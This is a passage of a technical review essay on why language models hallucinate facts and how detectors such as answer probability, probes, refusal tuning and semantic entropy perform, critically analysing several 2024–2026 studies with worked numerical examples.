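They then hid the subject by blocking attention to it. Suppose the model answers "Chicago" to the Obama sentence. With "Barack Obama" hidden, only "was born in the city of" remains, and the model will presumably spread its probability over large cities in general, which is a big change. The paper's contrasting example is Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned little. It may answer "Portland", but its probability was already spread over cities in general, so hiding her name changes little.

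If P is the original distribution and Q is the one with the subject hidden, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ). With natural logarithms its maximum is log 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with no answers in common. For example, suppose that hiding the subject leaves ten cities with a probability of 0.1 each. If the model had originally put 0.9 on Chicago and split the rest evenly among the other nine, the divergence is 0.37. If it had put only 0.3 on Portland and split the rest evenly, the divergence is 0.03.

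Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence of the right answers. They call a wrong answer above it an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer an unassociated hallucination.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this rule, 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's are associated. These errors resemble Yu and colleagues' extraction hallucinations, but the rule tests only whether the subject influenced the answer, not whether the model had retrieved the true one. The threshold is also strict. Many right answers must fall below their own average and would be classed as unassociated by the same rule, but Cheang and colleagues keep all the right answers in one group.

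### What happens inside the network

In the early layers, the subject's vectors were about as long in associated hallucinations as in right answers. In unassociated hallucinations they were shorter in nearly every layer, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15 of LLaMA. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to training, because names that appear often in the training text tend to produce longer vectors. The vectors for unfamiliar names also lined up less well with the directions to which the MLP weights respond most strongly.

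In the middle layers, the vector that attention passed from the subject to the last token was large for right answers and associated hallucinations and smaller for unassociated ones. This result counts against earlier proposals to treat strong attention to the subject as a sign that an answer is right. The difference between the groups was largely to be expected, though, because Cheang and colleagues had defined them by blocking the same attention, as they acknowledge.

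They compared the last-token vectors within each group by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was about 0.9 in the early layers for every group, since all the prompts use a few templates. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for right answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. Apparently, information about particular people had made the vectors in the first two groups less alike, while the vectors for unfamiliar people still mostly reflected the template.

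A second measure, the silhouette coefficient, is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. For LLaMA, it was 0.40 between right answers and unassociated hallucinations, and 0.002 between right answers and associated hallucinations.

The output distributions followed the same pattern, with low entropy for right answers and associated hallucinations and much higher entropy for unassociated hallucinations. The model therefore tends to be confident in an error like "Chicago" but visibly uncertain when it guesses an answer like "Portland".

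### Five detectors

Cheang and colleagues tested five ways of detecting errors. Two are simple scores, one based on the probability of the answer and the other on the popularity of the subject, measured by monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page. The other three are probes. One uses the subject's vectors, another uses the attention weights from the last token to the subject, and the third uses the last token's vector in the final layer.

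They trained and tested the probes separately on associated and unassociated hallucinations. For each kind, they used 1,000 hallucinations and 1,000 right answers for training and 200 of each for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. These are the average AUROCs.

| Signal | LLaMA: associated | LLaMA: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
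| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probe on subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

On unassociated hallucinations, every detector does well. On associated ones, the two simple scores are no better than guessing, and Mistral gave its associated hallucinations slightly higher probabilities than its right answers. (The paper's appendix gives different Mistral figures for popularity and for the subject probe, but the contrast between the two kinds of error remains.)

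The best probe detects some signal in associated hallucinations, but too little to be very useful. At a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token probe for LLaMA caught 60% of these hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers. The matching probe for unassociated hallucinations caught 87% and wrongly flagged 7.5% of right answers.

Sampling several answers to the same question helped a little. Cheang and colleagues took 200 questions from each group, sampled five answers to each and scored how well the answers agreed. For LLaMA, the AUROC of this score was 0.84 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 on associated ones. The 0.62 is well above the 0.49 for answer probability, so some associated hallucinations do change when the model answers again.

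### Popular subjects and pooled scores

Popularity doesn't help detect associated hallucinations, because they mostly concern popular people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three bins by page views. In the least popular bin, 5% of LLaMA's answers were right, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. In the most popular bin, 52% were right, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated hallucinations. Low popularity is therefore a useful warning, since nearly every answer about an obscure person was wrong. But popularity can't distinguish a "Chicago" error about a famous person from a right answer about the same person.

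Cheang and colleagues argue that if people mostly ask about popular subjects, associated hallucinations may make up a substantial part of the errors they see. That seems right, although even in the most popular bin there were more than twice as many unassociated hallucinations as associated ones.

A single AUROC for all errors can hide this problem. AUROC is a share of correctly ordered pairs, so when the two kinds of error are compared with the same right answers, the pooled score is a weighted average:

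pooled AUROC = w × AUROC(associated) + (1 − w) × AUROC(unassociated)

Here w is the associated share of the errors. For LLaMA, w is 1,406 out of 8,787, or 0.16. The pooled AUROC for answer probability is therefore 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86, or about 0.80. That would be a respectable score in a paper on hallucination, but readers couldn't tell from it that the detector did no better than chance on about one error in six.

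Among popular subjects, w rises to 14 out of 48, or 0.29. If the detector does as well on each kind of error there as it does overall, its pooled AUROC is about 0.75, a drop of only 0.05 even though the share of errors it cannot detect has nearly doubled.

(This formula works for answer probability and popularity, which give every answer a score on the same scale. It would not be right to combine the probe scores of 0.69 and 0.93 this way, because they come from two different probes. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of both kinds of error, the AUROC was about 0.8.)

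Suppose a model gives 100 answers about popular people, of which 52 are right, 14 are associated hallucinations and 34 are unassociated ones. We then flag the least probable answers, using a threshold that flags 10% of the right ones. An AUROC of 0.49 suggests that we would also flag about 10% of the associated hallucinations. An AUROC of 0.86 suggests that we would flag about 60% of the unassociated ones, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. About 73 answers would remain, of which 47 would be right, 13 associated hallucinations and 14 unassociated ones, after rounding. This filter is useful because it removes 22 of the 48 errors. But associated hallucinations rise from 29% of the errors to nearly half of those that remain, and people have been told to trust the answers that were not flagged.

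### Does the sorting build in the result?

The answer-probability row of the table has a problem. Hiding the subject may sort the errors by confidence as well as by association. If it does, we should expect confidence to detect one group and miss the other.

The earlier example with ten cities shows how this could happen. The subject raised the probability of the model's answer in both cases, from 0.1 to 0.9 for "Chicago" and from 0.1 to 0.3 for "Portland", but the divergence was more than ten times as large for "Chicago", the confident answer. A threshold between 0.03 and 0.37 would classify "Chicago" as an associated hallucination and "Portland" as an unassociated one, even if both answers came from something the model had learned about the person.

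Confidence and divergence don't have to go together. If a model gives "London" a probability of 0.9 with or without access to the subject, the divergence is zero, and this confident error counts as unassociated. If access to the subject makes the model spread its probability evenly over ten villages that would otherwise get none, the divergence is at its maximum, and the error counts as associated despite the model's low confidence. But the entropies that Cheang and colleagues report suggest that most associated hallucinations were confident and most unassociated ones were not.

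So some of the gap between 0.49 and 0.86 comes from how the errors were sorted. Sorting them directly by probability would make the gap even larger but uninformative. The threshold adds to the problem, because associated hallucinations must have a higher divergence than the average right answer, while right answers can have any divergence. It would have been fairer to compare associated hallucinations only with right answers above the same threshold, or to compare right and wrong answers with equal entropy. Cheang and colleagues report neither comparison.

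Their experiments on damaged vectors do not fully settle whether associated hallucinations are recalled in the same way as right answers. They corrupted the subject's vectors and the last token's vectors, one layer at a time, and found that these hallucinations were affected much as right answers were. They offer this as independent support, since the sorting had used only attention. But they again measured the effect by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which will tend to be smaller for any answer the model gave with low confidence before the damage.

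The popularity row is better evidence because Wikipedia page views do not come from the model and were not used in the sorting. The contrast is still just as large, at 0.48 against 0.87. The two groups of errors must therefore differ in something besides the model's confidence, most likely familiarity with the subject.

The probes matter most, I think the table suggests, because they did not have to rely on confidence.

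The probes were trained on 1,000 labelled examples of each kind and could use any pattern in their input vectors. If the network contained a strong, simple marker of falsehood, a probe should have detected it, regardless of how the errors had been sorted. The best result was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72. This is clearly above guessing, but it suggests that the vectors these probes used contain only a faint trace of the difference between right answers and associated hallucinations.

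Mistakes in the answer key could also make that trace look fainter than it is. A person may have had more than one spouse, for example, and a model might name one who is missing from Wikidata. That answer would depend on the subject as much as any other right answer does, so it could easily be classed as an associated hallucination, and no detector could be expected to tell it apart from the answers marked right. If a fifth of the associated hallucinations were really right answers, a probe with an AUROC of 0.74 on the genuine errors would score 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.74, or 0.69, overall. Cheang and colleagues do not estimate how often this happened.

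The scores for unassociated hallucinations may be somewhat too high, because the three groups may differ in the relations they cover. The paper does not break the groups down by relation. If, for example, most right answers were dates of birth and most unassociated hallucinations were names of mothers, a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question.

The results are also limited in scope. Both models are small and got most of the questions wrong, and the answers were only a name or a date. Cheang and colleagues did not test long answers or reasoning models, or ask the models to state their confidence. A larger model has learned more about obscure people, so it may make fewer unassociated errors, and associated errors could then be a larger share of those that remain. We can't tell from these experiments whether that happens.

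### Training a model to refuse

Developers can also try to prevent hallucinations by refusal tuning, which trains a model further to decline questions it would get wrong. In one run, Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. In a second run, they replaced the refused questions with 1,000 that had produced associated hallucinations. They tested both versions on 200 new questions from each group.

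The version trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new questions that led to such hallucinations. The version trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated ones, and 23.5% of the questions that led to unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the hallucinations sit inside the network. Unassociated hallucinations sit close together, so a model can learn one pattern that covers them, while associated hallucinations are scattered among the right answers.

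The first version also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those that the model had originally answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to refuse before an associated hallucination than before a right answer, which is more telling than the gap between 82% and 33%. If these rates held for the 100 answers about popular people, refusal tuning would remove about 28 of the 34 unassociated hallucinations but only four of the 14 associated ones, and it would also remove about 15 of the 52 right answers.

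### Uncertainty that does not reach the answer

Ruscio and Thompson (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*. They argue that models reliably detect when uncertainty is warranted, and that they hallucinate because this information has little effect on the output.

Several open models were tested on three sets of questions. The factual set has 500 easy questions, such as what the capital of Greece is, and the models answered more than 85% of them correctly. The impossible set has 2,000 questions that either have no answer, such as what George Washington's TikTok username was, or lack context, such as "Who won the Super Bowl that year?" The hallucination set combines TruthfulQA with PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and the models answered 20 to 30% of it correctly.

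For each layer, Ruscio and Thompson averaged the activations for the factual questions and for the uncertain ones, and called the direction from the first average to the second the boundary vector. In the last layers of Qwen-2.5, the average position along this direction was −22.5 for factual questions, 93.9 for the hallucination set, which contains questions the model usually got wrong, and 125.0 for impossible questions. So along this direction, the model's activations for the hallucination set were much closer to those for impossible questions than to those for the easy factual ones.

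The activations for uncertain questions also spread out in more directions. Ruscio and Thompson measured this with local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances between neighbouring points to estimate how many directions the points vary in. Their tables for language models show that it is about 1.2 to 1.6 times as high for uncertain inputs. They describe it as two to three times as high, which fits the image generator they also tested, where it rose from about 5.0 to 12.5, but not the language models. Some of the increase in language models may come from the questions themselves, because a set that asks for the capitals of Greece, Poland and Sweden is less varied than one that covers goblins, discount codes and Napoleon's pet dinosaur.

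One way to test whether the internal difference affects the output is to push the activations along the boundary vector. Small pushes changed the output about as much as small pushes in a random direction. Large pushes had more effect. In the late layers of a small Llama model, a large push along the boundary vector changed the most probable next token 66% of the time, compared with 43% for a random direction. In a small Qwen model, the figures were almost equal, at 16% and 15%.

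Ruscio and Thompson then used the internal difference to change the output. They trained a linear classifier to tell factual questions from uncertain ones by their activations in a middle layer, and used its output to raise the score of a word such as "unsure". Refusals on the hallucination set went from 0% to 100% in the Llama model and to 99.75% in the Qwen model. This shows that the classifier could recognise those questions, but a model will produce any word given a large enough increase in its score. They do not report how often the method also made the models refuse easy questions, which is needed to judge it. Refusal tuning can suppress right answers, and Cheang and colleagues lost 29.5% of theirs that way. Even on the hallucination set, refusing every question means giving up the 20 to 30% that the models would have answered correctly.

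The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare different things. Cheang and colleagues compare right and wrong answers to the same four kinds of question. Ruscio and Thompson compare easy questions with difficult or impossible ones, and do not separate right answers from wrong ones within the difficult set. A network can respond differently to a question about Washington's TikTok username than to one about the capital of Greece without containing any information about whether a particular answer is true. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues' probes separated right answers from errors about unfamiliar people with AUROCs of up to 0.93.

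The two papers differ on how much of the uncertainty reaches the output. Ruscio and Thompson describe it as "functionally silent", but in Cheang and colleagues' experiments unassociated hallucinations had visibly higher entropy, and answer probability alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.86. Ruscio and Thompson's own figures are mixed. Average confidence in Qwen-2.5-7B was almost the same for factual questions (0.251) and the hallucination set (0.244), but in Llama-3.1-8B it fell by about half, from 0.047 to 0.024. These values are too low to be a model's confidence in an easy answer, such as Athens for the capital of Greece, so the averages may include layers far from the output or words that come before the answer. It seems more likely that uncertainty about unfamiliar subjects often does reach the output probabilities, but that the model picks an answer anyway and doesn't express the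 uncertainty in words.

Ruscio and Thompson also mention two kinds of hallucination in an appendix. In one, the model guesses and its output has high entropy. In the other, the model is confident because part of what it retrieved fits a strong expectation from training. These sound much like unassociated and associated hallucinations, but the main results do not separate them. TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions probably include many confident errors, and PopQA's obscure subjects probably produce many guesses, so separate results for the two collections would have helped. Without them, there is little reason to expect that connecting the boundary vector to the output would stop a model from saying Obama was born in Chicago.

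## Errors that follow correlations in the training data

If people whose surnames end in "-kov" mostly come from Russia in the training text, a model may confidently give Russia as the birthplace of a stranger called Petkov. (Petkov is a common surname in Bulgaria.)

Wang and colleagues (2025) studied guesses like this experimentally in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They attribute many hallucinations to spurious correlations, which are superficial but statistically strong links in the training data, such as between surnames and nationality. Because they set the strength of the association themselves before training, they did not have to sort errors, as Cheang and colleagues did, by a measure that may also reflect confidence.

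### Invented people and a surname rule

The researchers invented 20,000 people and gave each one six attributes: a date of birth, a birthplace, a college, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. Gracie Tessa Howell, for example, comes from Camden, New Jersey, studied biomedical engineering at Buena Vista College and works for UnitedHealth Group in Minnetonka. Her date of birth is in 2081, so she is unlikely to appear in any model's other training data.

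A rule then links each surname to one value of an attribute, such as a birthplace. Each person follows the rule with probability ρ. At ρ = 0, surname and birthplace are unrelated. At ρ = 0.9, about nine in ten people named Howell have the birthplace linked to that surname, and the rest get theirs at random.

The training text described each of the first 10,000 people using 50 sentence templates. Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on this text, then on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 of these people. They also continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on a mixture of web text and reworded biographies.

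The researchers asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of people who were not in it. For the models trained from scratch, they created the unseen people by changing the middle names of known people, so Gracie Tessa Howell might become Gracie Marie Howell. For SmolLM2, they used 2,000 other invented people. A detector had to identify the answers about unseen people without an answer key.

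### What happened to the detectors

Some of the detectors use only the model's output probabilities. One is entropy, and another is perplexity, which for an answer of N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the perplexity is 2.5. If it is certain of both, the perplexity is 1. Other detectors look inside the network, and these include a score computed from the attention weights and linear probes on the activations.

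As ρ rose, the models increasingly gave strangers the birthplace that the surname rule predicted, and AUROC fell for all of these types of detector. Both changes occurred in the models trained from scratch and in SmolLM2. With wrong flags limited to at most 5% of the answers about known people, the detectors also caught fewer of the answers about strangers as ρ rose.

The rule makes strangers' birthplaces easier to guess, but this need not stop an entropy detector from separating strangers from known people. Suppose there are 200 possible birthplaces. At ρ = 0, the best a model can do for a stranger is to give each place a probability of 0.005, for an entropy of 5.3. At ρ = 0.9, it can put about 0.9 on the place that goes with the surname, and the entropy falls to about 0.86. A well-memorised birthplace should have an entropy close to zero, so the detector could still rank every stranger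 above every known person and have an AUROC of 1. If the AUROC is lower, the model must be more confident about some strangers than the rule justifies, or less confident about some known people than it would be if it had memorised their birthplaces well.

One possible explanation is that the rule makes memorising birthplaces less useful for reducing the training penalty. This penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. At ρ = 0, memorising a birthplace removes a penalty of 5.3. At ρ = 0.9, memorising the birthplace of someone who follows the rule removes only about 0.1, because the surname alone gives the right place a probability of 0.9. The model could then answer most questions about known people from their surnames, just as it does for strangers. If so, even a probe with full access to the activations would find little difference between the two.

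Correlations that don't involve names can also make detection worse, so the altered middle names don't seem to be the main difficulty. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues set up the training data so that a particular question template tended to go with an attribute such as profession. Without this correlation, perplexity alone had an AUROC of nearly 1. As the correlation grew stronger, the AUROC of perplexity fell sharply and most of the other detectors got worse too.

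### Unknown people and false answers

The people in the test don't exist, so every answer about them counts as a hallucination. But if Wang and colleagues had assigned them birthplaces by the same rule, with ρ = 0.9, a model that followed the rule would have been right about nine times in ten, and 90% confidence would have been well calibrated.

The experiment therefore tests whether a detector can distinguish recall from inference, not whether it can distinguish true answers from false ones. This is still useful, because someone who asks where a real Petkov was born would want to know that the model inferred the answer from his name. But such a detector would flag every inferred answer, including the nine in ten that were right. It would need information about Petkov himself to flag only the false one, and by assumption the model has none.

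This makes the result less similar to the "Chicago" example. A model's training data contains a great deal about Barack Obama, including where he was born, so the model could in principle compare the two cities, but it has no true fact about the invented strangers to use for comparison.

### Refusal and larger models

Wang and colleagues also tried refusal tuning, in which 12% of the fine-tuning data paired questions about unknown people with the answer "I don't know". As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people. They also answered fewer questions about known people correctly, and refusals replaced nearly all of the lost correct answers. These errors in both directions fit the idea that the models relied on surnames for both known and unknown people.

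Refusals also failed to carry over from one attribute to another, even at ρ = 0. For example, a model that had learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar people's birthplaces would still invent employers for them. This suggests the model had learned when to refuse a particular type of question, not how to recognise unfamiliar people in general. Cheang and colleagues got refusals to generalise to new people, but they trained and tested on the same four relations.

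The models trained from scratch had between 11 million and 1.1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Wang and colleagues report that increasing the size did not remove these errors. A larger model could memorise facts about more of the people in its training text, but it could not memorise the birthplace of someone the text never mentions.

### Co-occurrence and confidence in GPT-5

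Nobody can set ρ for a finished commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate which associations such a model has learned. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. A language model extracted the people, places, organisations and other entities from each question. The researchers then measured how often these entities occur together with the answer, using the Jaccard index:

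J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of documents that mention the first entity and B is the set that mention the second. Suppose 2,000 documents mention "computer scientist", 1,000 mention the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and 218 mention both. The union has 2,000 + 1,000 − 218 = 2,782 documents, so the index is 218/2,782, or about 0.078.

One example question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery".

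| | "computer scientist" | "Sarita Vikram Adve" |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Computing Machinery (wrong) | 0.0785 | 0.0006 |
| American Academy of Arts and Sciences (right) | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Wang and colleagues think the model relied on the link between computer scientists and the ACM and ignored what it had read about Adve. The profession's index is about eight times as high with the ACM, the wrong answer, as with the right one. But Adve's own name also has a higher index with the ACM, as expected, since she is a fellow of that too. The error may therefore come from a true association with Adve that doesn't answer the question, much like "Chicago" for Obama.

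The Jaccard index is a poor measure of association for people with few mentions. If only ten documents mention a person, and all ten are among 10,000 that mention the ACM, the index is only 0.001. The low values in the right-hand column are therefore not evidence that Adve has a weak link to either society. An answer that appears in very many documents also tends to have a low index with everything else.

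For the main result, the researchers divided the answers into five buckets by co-occurrence and measured confidence in two ways. They asked the model to state its confidence, and they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning and recorded the share in the largest group. Both measures rose with co-occurrence, so confidence follows a statistic of the training text, or at least of Wikipedia, which is part of most models' training text.

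Whether this defeats a detector also depends on the right answers. Strong associations support right answers too, so average confidence could rise with co-occurrence simply because the model is right more often. Even a rise measured only among wrong answers would not show that the detector fails, because confidence in right answers may rise as well. Suppose wrong answers have a confidence of 50% and right ones 70% in the bucket with the weakest co-occurrence, and 80% and 100% in the bucket with the strongest. Confidence then separates right from wrong perfectly within each bucket. If we pool the buckets, though, the wrong answers at 80% outrank the right ones at 70%, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75 if all four groups of answers are the same size.

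In that example, a detector could recover the lost accuracy by comparing each answer only with others that have similar co-occurrence. This would not work if the model were equally confident in right and wrong answers within the strongest bucket, as was roughly the case for the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied. A plot of average confidence against co-occurrence would look much the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the upward trend alone which is closer to the truth for GPT-5.

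### The kernel argument

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why confidence fails. It concerns kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new point by combining the labels of the training points, with more weight on similar ones. The prediction is

f(x) = k(x, X) [k(X, X) + λN·I]⁻¹ Y

where X contains the N training points, Y contains their labels, k measures the similarity of two points, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ makes the method prefer a smooth curve to an exact fit.

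Every label is +1 or −1. In part of the space the labels are strongly correlated with location, with 99% of them +1 in one half of that region and 99% −1 in the other. In the rest of the space the labels are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely, to represent facts that a learner can only memorise, such as birthdays.

The size of f(x), ignoring its sign, serves as the learner's confidence, and a detector flags any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold. A new point in the correlated region has many neighbours with the same label. If 99 of every 100 neighbours are +1, their average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so a learner that generalises predicts about 0.98. In the random region, the neighbours cancel out and the prediction is close to zero. With plenty of data, three versions of the method end up with roughly these confidences:

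| | Seen, correlated | Seen, random | New, correlated | New, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth fit (λ above 0) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Pure memorisation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact fit that also generalises | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

The smooth fit loses the memorised facts, so the detector would flag them as guesses. Pure memorisation makes guesses easy to detect, but the learner can't make useful predictions about new cases. A language model has to memorise and generalise, so the last row is the closest to it. In that row, a threshold of 0.5 catches guesses in the random region but misses all of them in the correlated region. The learner is confident in those guesses because it generalises from the correlation, which is also why it is useful on new cases.

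Wang and colleagues conclude that any fixed threshold fails in the correlated region, but their proof covers only thresholds below 0.98. In the last row of the table, a threshold of 0.99 would accept every point the learner had seen and flag every point it hadn't. The gap in confidence between seen and new points would be wider if the correlation were less reliable. If 90% of the labels agreed, confidence would be about 0.8 on new points and 1 on memorised points.

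In practice, that gap seems to disappear. When the researchers trained small neural networks on this kind of data, AUROC fell steadily as the correlated region took up more of the space. AUROC covers every possible threshold, so choosing a higher one would not have prevented this decline.

The argument also leaves out much of what a language model does. It applies to neural networks only in the limit where they are extremely wide and the similarity between inputs stays fixed during training. The learner outputs a single number, which can't also indicate that a case is unfamiliar, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found directions in a language model's activations that do mark familiarity. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a probe must fail, and the evidence of probes failing comes from the surname experiment. Finally, 99% of the labels for new points in the correlated region would match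 the learner's prediction, so most of what the theory counts as hallucinations would be correct, as with the invented strangers.

### When a false association outweighs a true one

The surname experiment has one strong association and no competing fact. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, study prompts associated with both a false answer and a true one. They gave the open model OLMo-7B a text about a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". The intended answer was Elvis Crespo, but the model produced Elton John, who is English. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John a more likely answer, presumably because he wrote songs for the film.

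They define the association between some words s in the prompt and some words o in the output as

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in output | s in prompt) / P(o in output) ]

Suppose Elton John appears in 1% of a model's outputs overall, but in 20% when the prompt mentions *The Lion King*. The association is the natural log of 20% / 1%, or about 3.0. The words don't have to be next to each other, so "singer" and "El" can have a combined effect even with a sentence between them.

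If the parts of a prompt act independently, their associations with an answer add up. The model hallucinates when the total is greater for the false answer than for the true one, and Sun and colleagues argue that a single group of words often dominates. If the false association is much stronger, the model is confidently wrong. If the two are about equal, the model may give either answer by chance. If both are close to zero, as with a very obscure subject, the model's answers should vary. These cases correspond roughly to associated and unassociated hallucinations.

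The surname rule fits this account well. With 200 birthplaces and ρ = 0.9, the association between a surname and its birthplace is log(0.9/0.005), or 5.2. This is almost as strong as the association for a perfectly memorised fact about one person, which is log(1/0.005), or 5.3.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful. The phrases "Lion", "King" and "Lion King" overlap, so adding up their associations counts the same evidence more than once. Sun and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the true and false answers are about equally common. But Elton John is much more famous than Elvis Crespo. If his name is 100 times as common in the model's outputs, that adds log 100, or 4.6, to his total before the prompt has any effect. The false answer could then win even if the prompt had a stronger association with the true one. In the NeurIPS version, Sun and colleagues describe the winning associations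 as "more frequent but non-factual", which allows for this possibility.

They also built a tool that finds the words responsible for a given hallucination. It replaces random parts of the prompt with similar tokens 512 times, records how often the same false answer comes back, and searches for the group of words most strongly associated with it. To test the tool, they kept half of the prompt's tokens, filled the other positions with new text and checked whether the hallucination returned. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it returned 46.5% of the time when their tool chose which half to keep, against 19.8% for the best standard method they tested. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. The comparison favours their tool because it searches for words that bring the error back in altered prompts, while the other methods score each token within the original prompt. On biographies,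 the task most like the questions about Obama, the tool's rates were only 29% for Llama and 17% for OLMo.

In one case, a user asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper from a link, and it summarised a different, very famous paper on the Adam training method. It made the same error when random characters replaced most of the request, leaving only fragments of the link, so the wrong answer was very stable by the usual standard of robustness.

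OLMo's training data is public, so Sun and colleagues could also check where the associations came from. For each hallucination, they took the training documents that contained the trigger words and calculated the share that also contained the false answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. However, the analysis included only hallucinations, and correct answers presumably have triggers in the training data too. The framework also cannot flag an error by itself, because someone has to know which of the competing associations is true.

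### Relations that make answers easy to invent

If a model has no associations with a subject, it might refuse to answer or make something up. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that which it does depends partly on the relation. They invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four open models about them, so any specific answer counted as a hallucination. A model might say the United States when asked which country Tedoso Hall is in. It might refuse to name the chief executive of Dalete Systems, or it might invent a "Golan Vekstein".

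A relation is linear, in their sense, if a single simple formula takes the model's vector for any subject close to its vector for the matching object:

ô = W s + b

Here s is the subject's vector, ô is the predicted object vector, and the matrix W and vector b are the same for every subject. Lu and colleagues fitted W and b on three quarters of a set of real facts and tested them on the rest. Their score, Δcos, is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual object vectors, minus the similarity between the subject and actual object vectors. For example, if the formula raises the similarity from 0.1 to 0.9, Δcos is 0.8. In their examples, the country of a landmark scores 0.94 and the chief executive of a company scores 0.62.

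In all four models, the more linear relations had more hallucinations.

| | Correlation of Δcos with hallucination rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.19 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.84 |

The intervals are wide because each correlation is calculated from only 15 relations. The pattern also held in two larger Mistral models, with correlations of 0.90 in the 24-billion-parameter model and 0.58 in the 123-billion-parameter model.

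Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives the model a ready-made way to produce an answer for any subject, real or not. This is similar to the surname rule, but here the structure belongs to the relation and may not favour any particular answer. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and have not shown that the models use the formula when they answer.

A simpler explanation is that linear relations often have few possible answers. There are only seven continents, so a model can easily guess one, whereas a chief executive could have almost any name. The paper checks this explanation using several measures of how varied the real answers are. Linearity still predicted hallucination after most of these adjustments, but its effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the effective number of answers alone. This number is exp(H), where H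 is the entropy of the real answers, so it equals 7 if they are spread evenly over seven continents. Ease of guessing may therefore account for a good part of the result.

Linearity would be hard to use as a warning of hallucination, because it also correlates with right answers. When the models answered questions about real facts, they were more accurate on more linear relations. Their wrong answers about these relations were also more likely to be of the right type, such as the wrong country instead of a person who doesn't exist. Lu and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence before a model answers a question about a highly linear relation. But a relation's linearity score is the same for every subject, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within that relation.

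The hallucination rates also depended on the instructions. The main test told the models to answer "with a single short phrase", which discourages a refusal. Without that instruction the rates fell, and Llama produced only a handful of hallucinations. When Lu and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, the rates fell to zero or nearly zero for most of them. Apparently these models could usually detect that they had no information about Tedoso Hall. But the researchers tried this instruction only on invented subjects, so we don't know how many correct answers about real ones it would have prevented.

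## Wrong answers that a model repeats every time

Asking a question again is a simple way to find out whether a model is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 was about Adam Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy measures how much the repeated answers differ in meaning. Both fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Even detectors that don't rely on disagreement between answers get worse on these errors.

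### From ten samples to one number

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps. First, they sample ten answers to the same question. Next, they sort the answers into groups that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Honolulu" and "He was born in Honolulu" form one group. (They use another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge entailment.) Finally, they take the entropy of the groups:

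SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. It is calculated by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in the group, then rescaling so that the group probabilities sum to 1. If a model's probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

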